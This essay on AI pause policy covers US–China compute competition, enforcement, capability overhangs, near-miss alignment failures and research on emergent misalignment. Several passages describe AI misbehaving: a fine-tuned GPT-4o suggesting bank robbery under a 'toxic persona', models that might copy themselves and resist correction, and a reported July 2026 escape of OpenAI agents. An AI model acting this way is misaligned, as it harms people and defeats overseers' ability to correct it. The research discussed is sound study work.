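Computing power is China's main disadvantage. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that democracies had a substantial lead in computing power, and in November the US government announced further limits on sales of advanced chips to China. That month, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. But a developer with fewer chips can still reach a level the leader reached earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a quarter of the computation OpenAI used for the original GPT-4, and Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher.

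China also has more developers who could continue the work. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. An American law would need to restrain only a few companies to stop frontier work, but a treaty would have to monitor many more.

### What a pause in one country would do

The effect of an American pause would depend on how much Chinese developers rely on American models. Many train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a method called distillation. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Chinese model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 documents, describes this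 and similar projects.

*America First*, a 2026 blog post, suggests that if Chinese companies advance mainly by copying American models, they could catch up with American companies during a pause but would then have nothing new to copy. The United States might therefore be able to slow AI development worldwide without a treaty. The author calls this speculation and notes that Chinese companies have also invented methods that American ones now use.

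People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation matters. According to AsiaOne, an American official said Washington believes distillation is the main reason China has narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

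The next table shows what difference this would make if Chinese developers started seven months behind and American development stopped completely for two years. The last column gives the gap in months of progress at the old American pace.

| Chinese progress during the pause, compared with the old American pace | Time to catch up | Position after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Same pace | 7 months | 17 months ahead |
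| Half as fast | 14 months | 5 months ahead |
| A quarter as fast | 28 months | 1 month behind |

A pause of a few months would leave the United States ahead in all three cases. A two-year pause would keep its lead only if Chinese progress fell to less than about 30% of the American pace. Nobody has measured how far it would fall, and Chinese companies might spend more on original research once they had nothing left to copy.

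American companies might also stop releasing new models while continuing to improve them in private. *America First* suggests that this could slow other countries and preserve the American lead. But withholding models would do nothing to prevent an accident inside an American laboratory, and would make one harder for outsiders to foresee.

A pause might persuade China to slow down too, as Karnofsky hoped, but the early signs are mixed. In September 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who saw both sides of the American debate as attempts to hold China back. It appeared in *Global Times*, a state newspaper, so it is a better guide to official attitudes than to scientific opinion. Suspicion among readers in Beijing was understandable, since Amodei wanted to keep the limits on chip exports. The planned hotline between the two governments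 is a more hopeful sign. Xi Jinping has also said that AI must be "secure and controllable", which suggests he does not think racing ahead is always safe.

### Catching violations without starting a war

Governments are more likely to notice a large secret project than a small one. Inspectors who visit a site may still be unable to tell whether researchers there are making AI safer or more capable, since the two kinds of work often use the same experiments. A treaty could therefore make cheating slower and riskier without giving anyone proof that it had stopped.

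Imperfect detection also produces false alarms. Suppose there are 1,000 large AI sites, and ten are breaking the rules. If suspicious evidence turns up at 90% of the guilty sites and 5% of the innocent ones, governments will suspect nine guilty sites and about 50 innocent ones, so more than five in six alarms will be false. Inspectors could clear most of the innocent sites by visiting them, but only if the host countries let them in.

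Some proposals rely on force to uphold a ban. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and should fear a broken moratorium more than a war between countries. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues also permits strikes as a last resort. The argument for using force is that humanity could recover from a limited war but not from a hostile superintelligence. Belrose lists the temptation to attack countries outside the agreement among the dangers of a partial pause.

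*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that countries restrain one another through threats, without a ban. Under what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, each country would hold back from trying to dominate the world through AI because it expected its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert interference, go on to cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres if nothing else worked. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in roughly this position. To make it more stable, they recommend that governments agree on what would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspections.

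*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a similar arrangement with three alternatives. (This is Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, not Matthew Barnett, who opposes a long pause.) The paper rates the danger as follows.

| Approach | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coordinated worldwide halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
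| An American government project to dominate AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher doubt that threats of sabotage would keep the peace for long. Each country's security would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing its models but weak enough for rival governments to monitor and disrupt its work. That balance may exist while training requires huge numbers of chips, but they think this could change.

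Two researchers who favour a halt made these judgments. The low risk of war in the first row depends on international coordination. A ban that left out important countries and threatened to attack them would be closer to the last row, where the risk of war is high.

A government could also misjudge how close its rival was to superintelligence. Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation after an attack, and an attack would usually be obvious. To stop a superintelligence, a government would have to act before it was built, when the evidence might be heavy electricity use and an intercepted message. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have, even though United Nations inspectors had been back in the country for months.

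Force can also encourage secrecy. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then expanded its secret nuclear work. The attack may have set Iraq back, but the government also learned from it to hide its facilities better. A country that lost a data centre to an airstrike would probably do the same, and it would be less willing to admit inspectors.

Supporters of enforcement reply that clear rules could make mistakes less likely than the vague threats countries might make without a treaty, especially if a suspect country could clear its name by opening a site to inspectors. They also argue that governments could cut off a country's chip supply before anyone considered an attack, and that even without a ban, a country that expected to lose the race permanently might strike first.

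These replies are most convincing when the suspected country is small and depends on imported chips. They are weaker for the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries and also have nuclear weapons. Neither could safely bomb the other's data centres, so each would have to keep to an agreement mainly because it feared superintelligence and could see that the other was complying.

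## How a pause could end in a sudden jump in capability

AI could advance very quickly after a pause, even if every country kept to it. A ban on training larger models doesn't stop chipmakers from producing more and better chips, or researchers from finding training methods that need less computation. These improvements would build up while the models stayed the same, and developers could exploit them all at once when the pause ended or someone broke it. This build-up is usually called an overhang.

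The worry about an overhang is that AI would improve too suddenly, even if it got no further than it would have without a pause. Developers now release a somewhat better model every few months, and people find many of its faults before the next one arrives. After a three-year pause, the first new model could be three years of progress ahead of the last one, and nobody would have experience with the stages in between.

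A sudden jump in capability could make alignment harder. Developers can use models they already trust to test a new one, but that works best when the new model is only slightly more capable. Faults that would have shown up in a weak system, where people could correct them, might appear first in a system able to resist correction. Rivals would be making the same leap, so a company that stopped to run tests could fall years behind in a few weeks. There would also be less time to find out whether the new systems could suffer. Bostrom adds that society would have missed the chance to learn from living with weaker AI.

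### How large the leap could be

The size of the overhang depends on what the pause leaves running. Suppose compute grows by a factor *c* each year, and better methods divide the computation needed for a given result by a factor *a*. After *t* years, developers can do the equivalent of

*(c × a)^t*

times as much training as before. If compute grows 4-fold a year and methods improve 3-fold, three years give 12³, or 1,728. If the pause also freezes the world's stock of chips, only methods improve, and the leap is 3³, or 27. If it freezes both, there is no leap.

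Recent estimates change these figures a great deal. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of improvement in methods that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The table shows the jump after three years.

| Yearly growth | Pause stops neither | Pause freezes chips only | Pause freezes methods only |
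|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 4-fold, methods 3-fold | 1,728-fold | 27-fold | 64-fold |
| Compute 2.6-fold, methods 3-fold | 475-fold | 27-fold | 18-fold |
| Compute 2.6-fold, methods 60-fold | 3.8 million-fold | 216,000-fold | 18-fold |

With compute growing 2.6-fold, better methods add more to the overhang than chips do, even at the lowest estimate of progress in methods. At the highest estimate, freezing the chips would hardly reduce the overhang.

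A 1,728-fold leap would equal about three years of progress at the old pace. Epoch AI's capability index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so the leap would add about 42 points, nearly twice the gap between the original GPT-4 and Kimi K2.5. It would not make AI 1,728 times more capable, because each further gain in ability takes a larger increase in computation.

Progress on methods also depends on chips, because researchers find better methods partly by running experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) describes a model of the length of tasks that AI can complete. In this model, halving the growth rate of research compute eventually halves the growth rate of task length. If that model is right, freezing the chips would also slow progress on methods, and the leap would be smaller than 27-fold.

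### What happens to the risk

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a pause that begins when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning. Without a pause, AI would surpass human scientists in every field 18 months later. Compute keeps doubling every six months, including during the pause, and safety research continues. The table assumes that the leading country and its rival both pause. Gan gives the time AI would then take to surpass human scientists after a 36-month pause, and the times for the two shorter pauses follow from the same equations.

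| Length of pause | Time to finish after restarting | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 80% |
| 12 months | 11 months | 27% |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 7% |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 2.3% |

After a three-year pause, a process that would have taken 18 months takes less than four. The risk still falls steeply, because in this model a year of ordinary safety research removes almost two thirds of the danger from every later system. The low figures also depend on whether the first country to finish can end the danger from the other country's AI. If it can't, the risk is still 79% after a 24-month pause. Gan took many of the inputs from another group's illustrative scenario, so the pattern is more informative than the numbers.

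Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates that a one-year pause at the start of the 18 months would lower a 75% risk by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieved nothing during the pause. In this model, a powerful system is dangerous every month it exists, and the step to a stronger system adds a separate danger. After an early pause, the developer has more chips, so it spends fewer months at the later and more dangerous levels. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the world spends the extra year with a system that is already dangerous.

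But Gan assumes that a step is equally dangerous however fast developers take it, which leaves out the main worry about an overhang. To see how much this matters, let the danger per month of advancing be proportional to *vⁿ*, where *v* is the speed. Crossing a gap of size *G* takes *G/v* months, so the total danger is proportional to

*G × v^(n−1)*

Gan assumes that speed makes no difference, which is true if *n* is 1. If *n* is 2, advancing twice as fast is twice as dangerous. Half of the cumulative danger in Gan's scenario comes from the steps, and after an early one-year pause the developer takes each of them at least 35% faster. With *n* equal to 2, the faster steps would add at least 0.24 to the cumulative danger and the pause's other effects would remove only 0.17, so the pause would make a catastrophe more likely. Gan acknowledges that the result could reverse in this way, and nobody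 has measured *n*.

Growing compute also makes a pause easier to break. In the first model, a rival that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it resumed after a year of growth in compute, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. Inspectors would have less time to catch a cheat, so the agreement would need more inspections. In Gan's main example, after about 19 months the necessary inspections cost more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. Halving the cost of inspection would delay that point to almost 32 months.

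### Evidence from other technologies

If overhangs were common, we should see them in other technologies. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where progress stopped for an outside reason, such as a war or a law, and then caught up rapidly because an important input had improved in the meantime.

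Heninger found no good example. The closest was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a car with a jet engine set a new record. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. Speeds rose very quickly for two years after the 1963 record, though they never quite reached the earlier trend. Few people were trying to break the record, and he suspects that with more money at stake someone would have used a jet engine sooner.

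Progress in optical cables and particle accelerators also stalled and then jumped, but the causes were technical problems with the technologies themselves. Americans drank less alcohol after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that producers had accumulated cheaper methods. The comments on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a copy of the essay on another site, discuss the growth of the US Navy between the world wars as a possible partial example, but the other great powers' navies did not follow the same pattern.

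Heninger's explanation is that governments seldom lift a ban completely. The coalition that won the ban still exists when the ban is due to expire, and the industry that opposed it has less money and influence. Supporters of American nuclear power, which safety rules made expensive, hope that looser rules would make reactors ten times cheaper, but if an overhang had built up in line with the 1960s trend, they should expect reactors to become a million times cheaper.

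This makes a sudden jump less likely, but if the jump is avoided because the pause never really ends, people lose the benefits of advanced AI. The history also offers little evidence about a treaty that collapses when one country breaks it, since that country's rivals would then have strong reason to resume development as fast as they could.

### Limiting the build-up

A pause could also reduce the overhang by making chips less profitable. AI Impacts points out that AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips, and the only market for Google's specialised AI chips. Chipmakers therefore depend heavily on AI companies, whereas the makers of jet engines did not depend on racing drivers. In *Financial costs of an AI pause*, an investor tries to model the effect on markets and estimates that AI shares would fall by 34% to 69%, but calls the assumptions fairly arbitrary.

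The fall in demand would depend on the kind of pause. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would let companies keep selling access to their existing models, so they would still want chips to serve the more than a billion people who use AI. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A pause that did less harm to the industry would leave a larger overhang, because when it ended, companies could switch the chips they had been using to serve customers to training.

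Companies that did not already own the chips would have to pay for them. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that nobody is likely to scale up a thousandfold at once, because the returns are uncertain and the cost would be enormous. The second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a project a thousand times larger would cost at least $10 trillion. This expense limits how much of a jump could come from buying chips, but better methods cost almost nothing to copy.

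Governments could instead raise the limit in stages, but chips and methods would continue to improve in the meantime. After a three-year pause that didn't stop these improvements, developers would need another three years to use up the overhang if officials let AI advance at twice its normal pace, or a year and a half at three times the normal pace. Belrose doubts that governments would manage such a schedule carefully, and points out that progress during the release would still be faster than it would have been without a pause. A schedule also wouldn't help if the pause collapsed.

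### Why a fixed compute limit weakens

Scher and colleagues recognise that better methods also weaken any fixed limit on training each year. If a dangerous model would take 100 times the permitted computation to train today, a developer could train it legally in a little over four years with methods improving 3-fold a year, or in just over one year with methods improving 60-fold. Officials could lower the limit, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Barnett, who co-wrote the earlier comparison of sabotage threats with a halt, also expects problems from distributed training, which spreads one large job over many small sites.

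Using AI is becoming cheaper too. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 million today would cost about $450 in three years. The rate varies widely between tasks. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold a year at some levels of performance. A limit on training does not directly control any of these costs, though they would probably fall more slowly if nobody could train new models.

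Progress may also have sped up. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. This was probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR saw internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check the estimate.

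Later that month, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR analysed OpenAI's records of how well its base models predict unseen text. The prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Neither result isolates the effect of better methods, since both companies were also using more compute. The pattern also may not hold for every ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three of its four measures around the time that reasoning models appeared. The exception was a test in which models had only five attempts to write working code and could not use outside tools.

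If methods improved 9-fold a year instead of 3-fold, three years with frozen chips would allow a 729-fold leap instead of a 27-fold one. METR's explanation for the speed-up also supports Scher and colleagues' point that a ban may have to cover the use of existing models as well as training.

### When dangerous systems run on ordinary hardware

Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. If a model of that size became dangerous, governments would have to control how millions of people used their own computers.

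There would also be no reliable way to get rid of such a model. The largest open models take up about one terabyte of storage, which fits on a portable drive. Training normally leaves many copies on different chips, and Barnett notes that nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted them all. If the model could also copy itself and obtain computing power without human help, stopping it might be practically impossible. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers shutting down the global internet or destroying electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and doubts that even these would be sure to work.

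Barnett therefore thinks governments should worry most about developments they could not undo.

| How hard it would be to undo | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better training methods; the creation or release of a dangerous model |
| Difficult | Large numbers of untracked chips; distributed training; society's dependence on AI |
| Possible | Political influence of AI companies; governments' refusal to accept inspections |

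These are one researcher's judgements. Based on them, Barnett recommends measures that would keep a future halt possible without starting one, such as tracking chips, limiting the spread of chipmaking equipment and developing ways to monitor data centres.

Bostrom mentions an extreme case in which a pause holds until people can run superintelligence on consumer hardware. Almost anyone could then make the leap, including people who would ignore every precaution, and governments could prevent this only with the kind of surveillance that critics of a ban fear. Pausing isn't the only path to this danger, since methods would also improve without a pause, probably faster. But without a pause, the most careful developers might already have aligned systems that could help defend against dangerous ones. A pause that stopped those developers while methods kept improving would give up that protection.

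### Whether alignment research needs stronger models

A sudden leap would be less dangerous if researchers had solved alignment during the pause, but Belrose thinks a pause would hold them back. Researchers learn by trying a technique on a model, seeing how the model behaves and correcting what went wrong. During a pause, they could do this only with models at or below the permitted level. Belrose compares this to the years before GPT-3 (2020), when alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to study. They relied on theory and small experiments, which Belrose thinks produced little of lasting use.

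A pause now would still leave researchers plenty to study. When Belrose made this argument in 2023, the strongest model available was GPT-4. Today's models are far more capable and still misbehave in ways that nobody has fixed. Belrose's argument is stronger for problems that appear only in systems more capable than the pause allows, and Bostrom also expects progress to be fastest once researchers have the actual system to study.

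An experiment from August 2026 gives some support to both sides of the debate over a pause. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. A pause on large training runs would still allow this kind of work, since the models being improved were small. But the agents were themselves advanced AI, and better ones, which a pause could delay, might achieve more.

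The agents could measure whether each method worked, but nobody has yet learned to measure the failures people fear most after a leap. Researchers working on those failures have to judge which ideas are promising before they have clear results. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models can make such judgments by asking them to choose the better of two safety proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for random guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the best model may have been little better than chance.

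In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang reported that newer models did no better in a November rerun. Models had become much better at other tasks in the meantime, so general progress does not automatically improve their judgement about safety. This weakens the case for racing ahead to get better automated researchers. It also weakens any plan to pause and leave open-ended research to existing AI, since human experts would still have to choose what to work on.

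Some people who share Belrose's concern would start a pause only when a model failed specified safety tests. Researchers would then have more capable models to study, and the overhang would have less time to build up. But if the first model to fail the tests was already dangerous, copies of it would already exist when the pause began.

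## Why a nearly aligned AI could be worse than an unaligned one

Spending a pause on alignment research makes sense if an AI becomes safer as its aims get closer to human values. Brian Tomasik, in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, argues that getting closer can also make things worse. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have no wish to fill the universe with creatures that feel, though it might create some as tools. An AI that cared about people, or about something very like people, might create them in enormous numbers, and a small error in its aims could make their lives terrible. Tomasik calls this a near miss, because the attempt at alignment falls just short. (In accident reports the phrase means nearly the opposite, an incident that could easily have hurt someone but didn't.)

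### Two examples

Tomasik's first example, SignFlip, starts with a function *V* that scores every possible future according to human values. Programmers tell an AI to maximise *V*, but an error reverses the sign. The AI now maximises −*V*, so it looks for the future that people would rate lowest. The more accurately the programmers described human values, the better the AI can find that future.

Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. A cosmic ray could flip a bit in the AI's memory, but error-correcting memory would fix this. He finds a human slip slightly more worrying, and suggests that independent teams could each write the function so that a mistake by one would show up. People make such slips in ordinary instructions. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about a suspicious email.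 One of them meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

In the second example, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the universe with as many happy creatures as possible. The AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the brains it builds suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Because the AI isn't trying to cause suffering, there would be far less of it than if the sign of the AI's goal were reversed. But the AI would build so many minds that there could still be more suffering than in all of history.

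Moral progress could backfire in both cases. If campaigners persuaded the world to care about insects, a sign-flipped AI would have a reason to torment insects as well. In the other example, an AI that cared about animals might build cows instead of humans because cows need less computing power. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so by a crude count the AI could run 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. Anyone who thinks a cow's suffering matters more than 1/28 as much as a human's would consider a universe of miserable cows worse than one of miserable humans.

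### Tomasik's curve

Tomasik compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a government collects no revenue at a tax rate of 0% or 100% and the most at some rate in between. If nobody did any alignment research, the first superintelligence would not aim at human values at all, so the chance of narrowly missing them would be close to zero. The chance would be zero with perfect alignment, and it peaks somewhere in between. Further research increases the risk if the world has not yet reached the peak, and reduces it if the world is past the peak.

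A toy model (not Tomasik's) has the same shape. Suppose a developer has to point the AI at human values and then get all the important details right, with probability *x* of succeeding at each step. Failing at the first step is a wide miss. Succeeding at the first but failing at the second is a near miss, which has probability *x*(1 − *x*).

| Chance of success at each step | Wide miss | Near miss | Aligned AI |
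|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 80% | 20% | 16% | 64% |
| 95% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A developer who improves from 20% to 50% is much more likely to produce an aligned AI, but also more likely to produce a near miss. After that, further improvement reduces both kinds of failure. In reality, the risk of a near miss could peak at any level, and nobody knows whether today's developers are above or below it. The model also treats all near misses alike, although a reversed goal would be enormously worse than a universe of anxious minds.

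### One chance in a million

Tomasik also offers a rough calculation. Suppose that by default the future will contain about a millionth of the suffering that it could contain. An AI that opposed suffering could remove that millionth and no more, but if its goal were reversed, it would create the full amount. Call the full amount 1 and the chance of a reversal *p*. Giving the AI a concern for suffering then makes the expected amount of suffering larger if

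*p × 1 > 0.000001*

so a reversal need only be likelier than one in a million.

The result depends heavily on how bad the error is. If a mistake would create a thousandth of the possible suffering, which might be closer to MisconfiguredMinds, the threshold rises to one in a thousand. The default of a millionth is only an illustration. The threshold is low because suffering is rare compared with how much of it there could be, so an AI that tries to reduce it has little to gain and a great deal to lose. Someone who wants more paperclips has much to gain and little to lose, since a reversed sign would eliminate only the few paperclips that would have existed anyway.

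Tomasik still suspects that concern about suffering does a lot of good, at least among people who might research these questions, but he is less sure that developers should write it into an AI. He also points out that this calculation ignores the major benefits of alignment for anyone who values happiness.

His other doubt is that the curve shows only the risk from near misses, not the total risk of vast suffering. A paperclip maker would have no scruples about simulating minds in unbearable pain if the simulations were useful, while the AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand human values well enough to avoid the worst kinds of agony. Some near misses might also involve an AI that misunderstood sentience and therefore created fewer feeling minds than a fully aligned AI would. But outcomes like SignFlip are so terrible that even a very small probability of them could outweigh everything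 else. Tomasik says he has no firm opinion on which consideration matters more. He thinks people who worry about near misses would do better to study how to avoid them than to push for more or less alignment research in general.

### Keeping a design away from the worst outcomes

Yudkowsky's principle of staying far from worse-than-extinction outcomes is one way to avoid the worst near misses. Arbital applies it to an early AI that contains an exact description of human values. Anything that can calculate which future is best by that description can also calculate which is worst, so a single sign error could make the AI pursue the worst possible outcome. An extortionist could also use the description to work out the most effective threat against the AI.

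Being one step away from disaster is not always a reason to abandon a design. A calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is very close to one that gives −34, and its makers simply try to prevent the error. Yudkowsky thinks developers have to accept being this close to extinction, but not to anything worse.

An apparently easy solution is to give the AI a second value, *W*, as a decoy, much like the surrogate goal that DiGiovanni proposes against extortion. *W* ranks a meaningless number on a piece of paper as the worst possible event. If the sign of the AI's goal flips, the AI covers the universe with such pieces of paper, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips.

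The problem arises when the AI designs its successor. By its own standards, a universe covered in those papers is worse than anything that could happen to people. It also realises that almost nothing could cause this except a successor that inherits *W* and then goes wrong. So it leaves *W* out, and a flipped sign in the successor's goals would again lead to the worst outcome for humans. The designers could choose a decoy event that would sometimes happen anyway, which would give the AI a reason to keep guarding against it. They would then have to set its importance carefully, or the AI might neglect everything else to prevent it.

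Arbital recommends an early AI that carries out limited tasks and avoids all side effects except those its operators have approved. Such an AI would avoid doing terrible things without having a description of them. If its goal were reversed, it might still destroy the world, but it would have no description of terrible things to pursue. For the same reason, people who label training examples could give death and everything worse than death the same "bad" label, so that the AI never learns to tell them apart.

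That would also leave the AI unable to choose sensibly between extinction and something worse. One reader objected that it wouldn't care which happened, and that it would refuse to let a patient in hopeless agony die. Another reader doubted that anyone can teach an AI what people value without also teaching it what they hate, since learning that people value freedom from pain involves comparing that freedom with pain. Arbital acknowledges that simple errors might still lead an AI trained this way back to human values and their opposite.

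The principle is especially hard to apply to language models because they learn from huge amounts of human writing, including descriptions of torture and hell. Developers cannot easily keep the models from learning what people fear most, so they have to rely on training the models not to pursue it. Yudkowsky hoped not to depend on this kind of safeguard.

### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that safety measures can be harmful even if nobody tries to give an AI human values. They imagine someone watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. A fall now would break a few of her bones, but one from higher up would kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

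Their argument about AI has four premises:

- AI will at some point cause a serious failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect the result to be.
- Safety measures postpone the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when it comes.
- People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

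It follows that people should not take safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues know how implausible this sounds, and present the argument as a puzzle about which premise to reject. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because a clean scalpel does not grow more dangerous over time. They add in a footnote that the damage from AI may have no limit, since it could "enslave and torture us for eternity".

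Optimists reject the first premise. They think safety could improve faster than the danger grows, so the failure might never come. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. Control also gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, like hitting an ever smaller bullseye, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety kept pace with danger on average, it would occasionally lapse, and later lapses would involve more powerful systems.

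A second objection is that people could limit the damage, as they might put a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such measures would be reliable enough, and some damage, such as deaths, is irreversible. But they concede that fixing handles to the rock could be a great idea. The handles would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab them as she fell.

The third objection is that the argument covers only the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first attack will be on the town and fifteen times as deadly, but you should obviously still save it. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the case is less clear if destroying the village might lead the town to protect itself.

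That answer suggests that the argument works only if small disasters serve as warnings. An early failure might, for example, kill 10,000 people and make everyone give up advanced AI, while a late one would kill all eight billion. If we count only deaths among people now alive, a safety measure that prevented the early failure would be worthwhile only if it kept the chance of the late one below 1 in 800,000. That strict standard is close to Tomasik's one in a million for a similar reason, since a small certain loss is weighed against a vast uncertain one. But if people would carry on developing advanced AI after the early failure, the failure protects nobody, and preventing it saves 10,000 lives. Companies did not stop after OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, an incident that killed no one.

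The climber's case gives little support for developing AI quickly with less safety work. Unlike chalk, a halt would stop the climb. Cappelen and colleagues say that the policies that follow from the argument might include bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware. The argument counts most strongly against safety work that mainly makes companies and the public comfortable with deploying more powerful systems.

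### A reversed sign in 2019

OpenAI once reversed the sign of a training goal by accident. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an experiment in which people read excerpts from books, compared possible continuations and chose the most positive and happy one. Researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices, and then trained a language model to write continuations that the reward model scored highly. They also penalised the language model for moving too far from ordinary language. The ideal result of such training gives each continuation *y* a probability proportional to

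*ρ(y) × e^(r(y)/β)*

where *ρ(y)* is the probability that the original model gave it, *r(y)* is its reward, and *β* sets how strongly the training holds the model to ordinary language.

While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Normally this would have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training pushed the model toward the lowest scores while keeping its language fluent. In the formula, *r(y)* becomes −*r(y)*, so the continuations that people liked least become the most likely. The instructions had told people to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the excerpt it had to continue. The researchers were asleep during the training and found out when it had finished. They suggested letting the people who rate the text halt a training run, much as any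 Toyota worker can stop the production line with the Andon cord.

This was SignFlip on a small scale. The reversed model learned to write the text that the rule identified as worst, and Arbital warns that a full description of human values could guide a reversed AI in the same way. But the model had learned only a narrow set of preferences about prose, and it could only produce text, which its makers could delete. Developers of a far more powerful system would presumably run more checks, but if the system could resist correction, an error in its goal might be impossible to fix afterwards.

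### Emergent misalignment

A narrow change in training can also make a model's behaviour broadly hostile, even without an error in the training code. Betley and colleagues observed this effect, known as emergent misalignment, when they trained models to write insecure code. Their training data was 6,000 requests for Python programs, each answered with a vulnerable program.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They fine-tuned one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o only on wrong answers about cars. When a user asked it for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice. The effect also appeared in a reasoning model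 that was trained only with a score for each answer, higher for wrong ones. A score contains very little information, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the training activates something the model has already learned.

To find out what, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into distinct features. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training. They strengthened or weakened each one to see how the model's behaviour changed, and narrowed the list to ten. The most influential seems to represent a toxic character. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the badly trained versions behave better. Some of the reasoning models wrote about taking on a "bad boy persona" while working out their answers.

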